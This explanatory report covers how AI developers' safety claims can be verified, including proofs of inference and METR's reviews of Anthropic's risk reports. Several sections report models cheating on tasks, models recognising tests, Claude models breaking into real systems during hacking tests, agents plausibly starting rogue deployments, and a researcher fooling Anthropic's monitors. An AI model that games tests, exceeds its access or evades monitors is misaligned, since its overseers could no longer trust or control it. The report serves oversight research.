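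*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the technology company noze, reports that Anthropic and the firm Pattern Labs published a design like this in June 2025. They called it "just a sketch of our research". The review also notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the secure mode on its H100 chips protects against. This exclusion is a bigger problem for safety reviews than for most customers. A bank that rents a secure computer worries mainly about remote hackers, while a reviewer has to consider that the developer, which has the machine in its own building, might be cheating.

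Even if the hardware is sound, a matching hash shows only that a certain program ran, and someone has to read the program to know what it does. The reviewer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. This may still be better than trusting the developer, who usually has more to gain from a false safety claim.

### Proofs that a model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a particular published commitment produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. A reviewer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

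The difficulty has been cost. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting of verification researchers, making such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, though researchers have been closing the gap over the last two years. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry researchers. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measured costs:

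| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Chip time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

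Proving is faster when many requests are handled together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a rate of 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, but 17 for a single request. At those rates, a single 1,024-token request would take about a minute to prove, compared with an average of about nine seconds per request in the batch.

The time and storage required are practical for a safety test. For a refusal test with 1,000 prompts, each using the full 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours, and the proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time on 24 threads would take 4.7 hours. But the extra threads hardly speed up a single check, so a reviewer with enough memory could run 24 checks at once and finish in about 15 minutes.

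Proving every answer to every customer would take 72 times the normal chip time, which is far too much. Random checks may be enough, because the developer can make a proof after it has sent the answer. If customers demanded proofs for one answer in 1,000, chosen afterward, the proofs would add about 7% to the chip time. A developer that secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers would then have about a 95% chance of being caught within 300 checks (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the proof covers the exact computation that produced the answer. FlashProve's measurements used weights compressed to 4 bits, while the ordinary system in the chip-time comparison used an 8-bit format, and an honest developer that served one version and proved the other could fail a check.

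*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checking within a single answer. The prover records the steps of the computation in a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens randomly selected paths through them. On two smaller models, this cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Sampling is good at catching large deviations, such as the use of a completely different model, which would change almost every step, but it could miss a change confined to a few steps.

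Length limits FlashProve more than cost does. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. The agent in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* had a budget of 115,000 output tokens and usually failed. Tests of agents, which matter most for claims about hacking or automated research, are therefore far too long for the prototype.

The software may also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound, meaning that a prover can't get a false statement accepted except with negligible probability. But the research paper, the Lean version and the running code are separate, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise they match exactly. No one has formally checked the program that generates the protocol's proofs. An error there could not make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but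 it might leak information about the weights.

### Combining the tools

Together, these tools could support this report's opening sample claim about ProtocolQA, that a non-refusing model scored below 54% in each of five runs. The developer first publishes a hash of the questions, grading rules and threshold, and a commitment to the weights. An outside laboratory privately receives the hashed material, checks it against the hash and sends the questions to the model. The developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the laboratory grades the answers. The developer could not swap in a weaker model, change the threshold or misreport the score without the laboratory noticing, and the public would see neither the questions nor the weights.

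The laboratory would still have to watch for selective reporting. If a model picks its words partly at random, the developer could run each prompt many times and submit a valid proof for only the worst answer. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the random numbers in advance, for example by each contributing half of them.

Confirming that customers get the tested model is harder in this case, because the laboratory tested a version that doesn't refuse. The product has different weights and therefore a different commitment, so a proof about the tested version doesn't apply to the product. The developer would have to show separately how it made one version from the other, but proofs of inference don't cover training. They also don't cover classifiers or other software outside the model, unless someone extends the proof.

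A valid proof doesn't make a test informative either. A developer could commit in advance to the absurd test that counts the word "hibiscus", run it on secure hardware and prove every answer. A model that recognized the test and behaved well for that reason would also produce valid proofs. To judge whether ProtocolQA measures what holds a novice back, and whether the tester put enough effort into elicitation, someone needs to be able to read the test and try a better one.

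## What have outside reviews of developers' risk reports found?

METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk since 2025, and its reviews are the longest public series of their kind. In reviews from October 2025 and from March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was low or very low. But it also found factual mistakes and weak arguments, and in May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

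### October 2025: a checklist and a grading system

The first review was about *sabotage*, which Anthropic defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A model might, for example, poison the training data of its successor. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

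METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR's team read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for signs of unintended goals or behavior. It also asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist*. This is a list of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on and that only the developer could confirm. In paraphrase, they included the following:

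- Anthropic did not train the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- Anthropic did not penalize the model's written reasoning for mentioning deception, cheating or other misbehavior.
- Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR had enough access to get about as much out of the model as Anthropic's own staff could.
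- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the test results would be misleading.

Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption on the checklist and briefly explain why. This makes it harder for a company to mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, because the company would have to make a specific false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and arranged to interview employees who had not yet seen them. METR had completed only one interview when it published the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is very little evidence. METR published the questions without Anthropic's answers.

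The checklist did uncover an important mistake. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No public reader could have discovered this mistake. It affected the argument because such pressure makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behavior, as in Google's accidental training run.

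METR rated each of Anthropic's main claims on two scales. *Adequacy of information* measures whether the evidence is clear and whether a little more of it could easily have settled an open question. *Analytical rigor* measures whether the reasoning supports the claim. METR then stated separately whether it agreed with the claim, since a reviewer can agree for reasons that the developer did not give. It also sorted its objections into three grades:

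| Grade | Effect on the report's main conclusion |
|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change it |
| Significant issue | Raises real doubt about a claim, but does not affect the main conclusion |
| Critical issue | Likely to affect it |

An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version had nine minor and three significant ones. METR's final count of objections includes no critical issues for either version. The drop is a rough sign that the review improved Anthropic's report, but it does not measure any improvement in safety. A developer can resolve an issue by rewording a claim or explaining something in private, and some of the issues in the final version were new.

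There were three other significant issues. The first two were METR's concerns that Opus 4 might recognize a test or pursue a misaligned goal "instinctually", without writing down any reasoning. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR considered none of these serious enough to reject the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

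Anthropic also asked METR to comment on what it had redacted, and METR applied four tests:

1. **Scope:** What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** Are its stated reasons for the redactions sound?
3. **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. **Materiality:** Does the hidden material bear on any point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

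METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models, including estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for training between an earlier model and Opus 4. METR could not verify those estimates. On its recommendation, Anthropic added a public summary of what it had withheld.

### March 2026: low risk, doubtful tests

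In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR had read the five redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions, but none of the hidden information influenced its conclusions much.

METR was uncertain, however, about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognize, and Anthropic had not analyzed in depth how often it recognized them or how doing so changed its behavior. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared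 with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and cheating-detection methods for the two models.

A later discovery gives some support to METR's suspicion. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did not know about it when METR reviewed the model in February and March.

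Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the incident is not clear evidence of bad intent. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Still, preparing evidence for a reviewer led the company to something its own investigation had missed.

METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence about whether the model was safe in March, but it could not have supported the decision to release the model, because it did not exist yet. It is also better evidence about conspicuous misuse than about sabotage, since successful sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time.

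METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. For one important judgment, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. The company reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools.

The public system card added that three of the participants had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and that Anthropic's wording "somewhat overstates the results". Asking people to reconsider only their alarming answers can reduce the number of such answers but can't increase it.

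The result would be weak even without this problem. If the 16 participants were a random sample of a large staff, a result of zero would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of the staff believing that the model could replace a junior researcher (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Based on their original answers, 31% of the participants believed this.

### May 2026: a conclusion without adequate support

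METR was more critical of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low catastrophic risk through automating research and development in any field. METR accepted this conclusion but wrote that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this".

A staff survey was again part of the problem. METR objected that its sample was too small, its answer options too coarse, and its framing poor. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. This mistake probably did not reverse the finding, but a reader with only Anthropic's summary could not have noticed it.

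METR also found a gap in the overall argument. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research a great deal before then. A reader with only public information could have raised this objection, which became much more important later in the year.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report. Its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR's agreement is therefore evidence that the model was low-risk, but not that Anthropic had good grounds for saying so in February.

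METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment. Yet the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, the staff survey and monitoring for signs of faster progress. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a reader cannot check.

After METR reviewed Anthropic's report, Anthropic planned changes to it, and METR assessed those changes in an updated review. METR published both reviews and told readers to refer to the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have found it harder to tell how well Anthropic had supported its claim before an outsider objected.

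### October 2026: a review of the report alone

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, and they did not change any conclusion during the publication process.

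Such a review can still test much of the argument. The misalignment section in the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that Anthropic has considered enough ways in which things could go wrong. The company also lists reasons it might be mistaken. One is that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", which was one of METR's main concerns in March. A reader can assess whether the claims together justify the conclusion and whether the admitted weaknesses would overturn it.

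A reader cannot find out whether a safeguard works just by reading a risk report. Anthropic argues in part that its internal monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an earlier test of that monitoring, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic. The researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

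METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did, because they would have to plan the attack in writing. Had the monitors also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR needed inside access to establish both that the monitors were easier to defeat than a document might suggest and that current models were still unlikely to defeat them.

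### November 2026: eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most extensive work on Anthropic, METR investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. That is about six person-months, compared with four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

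Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models but could refuse individual requests. METR could reanalyze the scores and question the people who understood them, but it could not rerun the tests because it neither requested nor received access to the models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

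acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

Its main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. But the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to analyze them, and those choices matter a great deal.

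*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that an earlier Anthropic system card put the figure at about 1.7, before the data included the newest unreleased models. Those models make it less plausible that there was only one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in pace, though the public models alone could be read that way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader on the forum LessWrong replotted METR's published points and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration also fit well.

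| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier Anthropic system card, as reported by Mowshowitz | about 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos and a new trend, fitted by dprkay | 1.63 |

Every figure is above 1, so Anthropic has probably sped up, but the table does not show whether its pace has doubled. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to these tests than other developers' models are.

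METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

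The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Informal polls, in which employees voted with emoji, suggested that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them, and many of the experiments may fail.

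### The wording "not yet by a factor of 2"

The small difference between 1.9 and 2 matters under Anthropic's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes a threshold in the policy that has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI's automation of research is the reason.

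In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

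Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate, so it was not simply false, but it presented an uncertain estimate close to the threshold as a plain statement that the company was below it. Nobody could measure the rate precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. If METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2, even before considering other ways to analyze the data. A public reader could have asked for the central estimate and error bars, but only someone with the private report could have known that Anthropic itself thought it might be over the threshold.

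In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because companies set early warning thresholds so they can act before the risk becomes high.

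Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, argues from the public version that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said more cautiously in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Outsiders can argue about the first condition because METR published the models' scores as points on a graph. They are much less able to assess the second, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

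### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, state that there were redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

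These redactions are much harder to accept than the earlier ones under METR's four tests from 2025. They are large in scope and hide material that is central to the conclusions. The justification is plausible, since describing what speeds up one company's research could help its competitors, and faster progress across the industry might increase the risk. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that reason outweighs the loss of information. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

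METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redacting such evidence does more harm than redacting a single decisive number, because other experts might have looked at the same records and reached a different conclusion. For the same reason, an attestation works better for a simple fact, such as whether a file matches its hash, than for this kind of evidence.

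Public data can provide only a rough cross-check. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was of the same quality and no more verbose. Other METR staff disagreed with his modeling.

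Even if Kwa is right, the models did not necessarily improve twice as fast. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important. In that model, the rate of research progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so doubling their speed makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Estimating overall progress from a public figure about code therefore requires several assumptions, and the evidence on most of them is inside the company.

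### Faults that needed inside access

The March 2026 review gives some idea of how much confidential information helps a reviewer. METR left six significant and nine minor issues open. Only three of the 15 directly cite private correspondence with Anthropic, and all three are minor. METR based its most serious objections mainly on the argument in Anthropic's report, published results and its own tests. An expert with the public documents and ordinary access to the model could have raised most of these objections.

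Private information removed concerns more often than it created them. It led METR to drop two issues and downgrade a third from significant to minor. That third issue concerned Anthropic's automated check for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the check had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had reviewed those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Without inside access, a reviewer might have suspected a more serious gap, or might never have learned about the failure.

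In another case, Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The published score probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 had done, making the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

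These examples suggest that what reviewers can find depends on their access. Public readers can find faulty inferences, vague claims, missing alternatives and contradictions between two published documents, as with the survey of 16 employees. They can't easily find a false statement about training, an error in unpublished data or a private estimate that is less reassuring than the public one. To find those, a reviewer needs access to records and the right to ask follow-up questions.

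Giving reviewers access does not help with topics they are not examining. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had taken 11 months to notice a gap in a safeguard classifier for chemical and biological risks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports had covered sabotage, automated research and misalignment, so they offered no assurance about this safeguard.

### Reviews of other developers

For OpenAI, METR has mostly tested individual models. Before reviewing Anthropic's first sabotage report, it used a similar assurance checklist in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation and risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Such work can provide new evidence about a model's abilities, but it differs from grading every step of a developer's written argument.

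METR lists 15 model evaluations on its website, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement. The list includes no evaluations of models from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR says that xAI has given it access and tokens.

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* in May 2026. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of AI agents that they used internally. It covered whole companies instead of single models.

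METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether a company's AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a machine-generated summary of the report, METR concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. The summary also mentions 44 documented incidents of misaligned behavior, and monitors that caught more than 80% of attempts at misbehavior in artificial scenarios. If that rate held in practice, up to one attempt in five would go undetected. An agent might succeed more often than that if it planned for the monitors, or less often if it needed many steps.

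METR had planned to combine its assessments of individual companies into a public judgment about the whole industry. Companies may be more willing to share embarrassing information this way, since the public cannot easily trace a general finding to one of them, but this also makes the judgment less useful for checking a particular developer's safety claim. The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case examined one developer's argument step by step, but the reviewers had no inside access, so they could not look for the kinds of errors that METR found in Anthropic's private records.

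## Can a reviewer whom the developer admits be relied on?

A reader who accepts an attestation trusts the reviewer, and no longer only the developer, about evidence that the public can't see. This is an improvement if the reviewer is competent and has less reason than the developer to want a favorable answer. But the developer usually decides whether the reviewer gets in at all, so a reader needs to know the terms of the arrangement:

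- who chooses the reviewer
- who pays
- who decides what the reviewer may see, and for how long
- who can remove passages from the findings or stop their publication
- who can end the arrangement, and whether the public would find out

Bad terms can make a report less informative even if nobody lies. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of serious faults and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer reports every fault they find, a clean report is five times as likely when there is no fault as when there is one (1/0.2). If they leave out half the faults they find, perhaps because the developer disputed them, the ratio falls to about 1.7 (1/0.6), but the clean report looks the same to a reader.

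### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence about such terms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required plants that might pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the selected plants, they made four changes:

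1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those should have failed, even if all 7 that the auditors reported really were over the limit. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best, so it was almost worthless as evidence.

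Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from better auditors.

The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a typical plant under the new system would be cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old one.

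The experiment shows that auditors who know how to measure correctly may still report false results if the company they audit can replace them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together.

It is harder to say how far this applies to AI. The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor by remeasuring the same chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a model has dangerous goals. A second reviewer could still regrade a random sample of transcripts, which would catch careless or dishonest grading but not a badly designed test. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job, while very few organizations can assess the most capable AI models, so assigning them at random would often select one with the wrong expertise.

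Pollution in Gujarat probably fell because the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish plants, even by closing them. A reviewer of an AI company can usually only publish its findings. If the developer has no penalty to fear, it may not change what it does in response to an honest report.

### The terms at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access like that of employees. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

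EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on risk. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

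The power to redact may be broader than this suggests. METR states that, for its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Work on that assessment began in August, before the October announcement, so the terms for the embedded team may differ.

In exchange, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right comes from an approach to transparency that METR published in October 2026. It lets METR keep readers from mistaking a censored report for a complete one. But readers still can't judge the redacted material, and METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

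The power to redact a report can have a similar effect to a veto, because the company may be able to remove the facts that make the report's conclusion convincing. A reviewer could limit this by agreeing with the company in advance on narrow categories of information that can be redacted, such as instructions for weapons or details of training methods, and by letting a third party settle disputes about what falls into them.

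**A paid evaluator.** Anthropic has different terms with Accenture, a large consulting company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Accenture's evaluators will test models and safeguards and assess alignment.

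Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year. Even if Accenture received all of it, that would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, so the company as a whole would not depend on it. But Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work, may depend on it much more. Accenture also makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with leading developers.

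Financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit, but they have accounting standards to follow. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Without such standards, a reader has trouble telling a lenient evaluation from a strict one.

### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away. METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access, so Gyges thinks they have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

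METR, which needs companies to give it access, says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with them, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety.

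The pilot also included a "silent exit option", which let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. This may have persuaded hesitant companies to take part, but it could also lead to selective reporting. If companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the published assessment will make the industry look safer than it is. Readers can't tell from the list of companies that stayed whether any others left.

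These admissions don't show that METR changed a conclusion to please a company. METR says it stands by its claims. It sent companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for approval. After they commented, it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A good reviewer would leave out a claim that was both weak and irrelevant. The greater risk is that a reviewer who wants to be invited back will set a higher standard of proof for bad news than for good news.

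METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that METR is not financially independent because these tokens are worth millions of dollars. The tokens are less tempting than cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them and would need some way to run the models anyway. But if a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for the same work or do less of it.

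Gyges also traces an indirect financial link between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI safety, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that program gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but concedes that this can't be proved. METR's ban on donations from employees would not cover such a grant, because investors aren't employees. The link is weaker than direct payment, since Anthropic itself can't cut off the money.

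**Personal ties.** Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts such employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Readers who know about a conflict can give the reviewer's statements less weight, but they have no good way to decide how much less.

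A stricter rule could exclude many of the people who understand these models best, because the field is small and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies that build them. The remaining reviewers might be less lenient but miss faults because they lack experience. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the report by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

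Anthropic has thousands of employees, and METR told the press that it had about 35. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, so most of the organization could probably contribute to assessments. A small team can also find common faults by examining a random sample of records, if it picks the sample itself. But it can't cover every subject, and it may miss a fault in one Anthropic team's work while it studies another team's. Anthropic's plan to use several evaluators, including SecureBio for biological risks, partly answers this objection.

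METR's reviews are some evidence that it is independent. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said that the company's models may have crossed a warning threshold, which a reviewer who only wanted to please the company would not have published. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in every review. This could be because the risk was low or because METR was reluctant to disagree about what mattered most.

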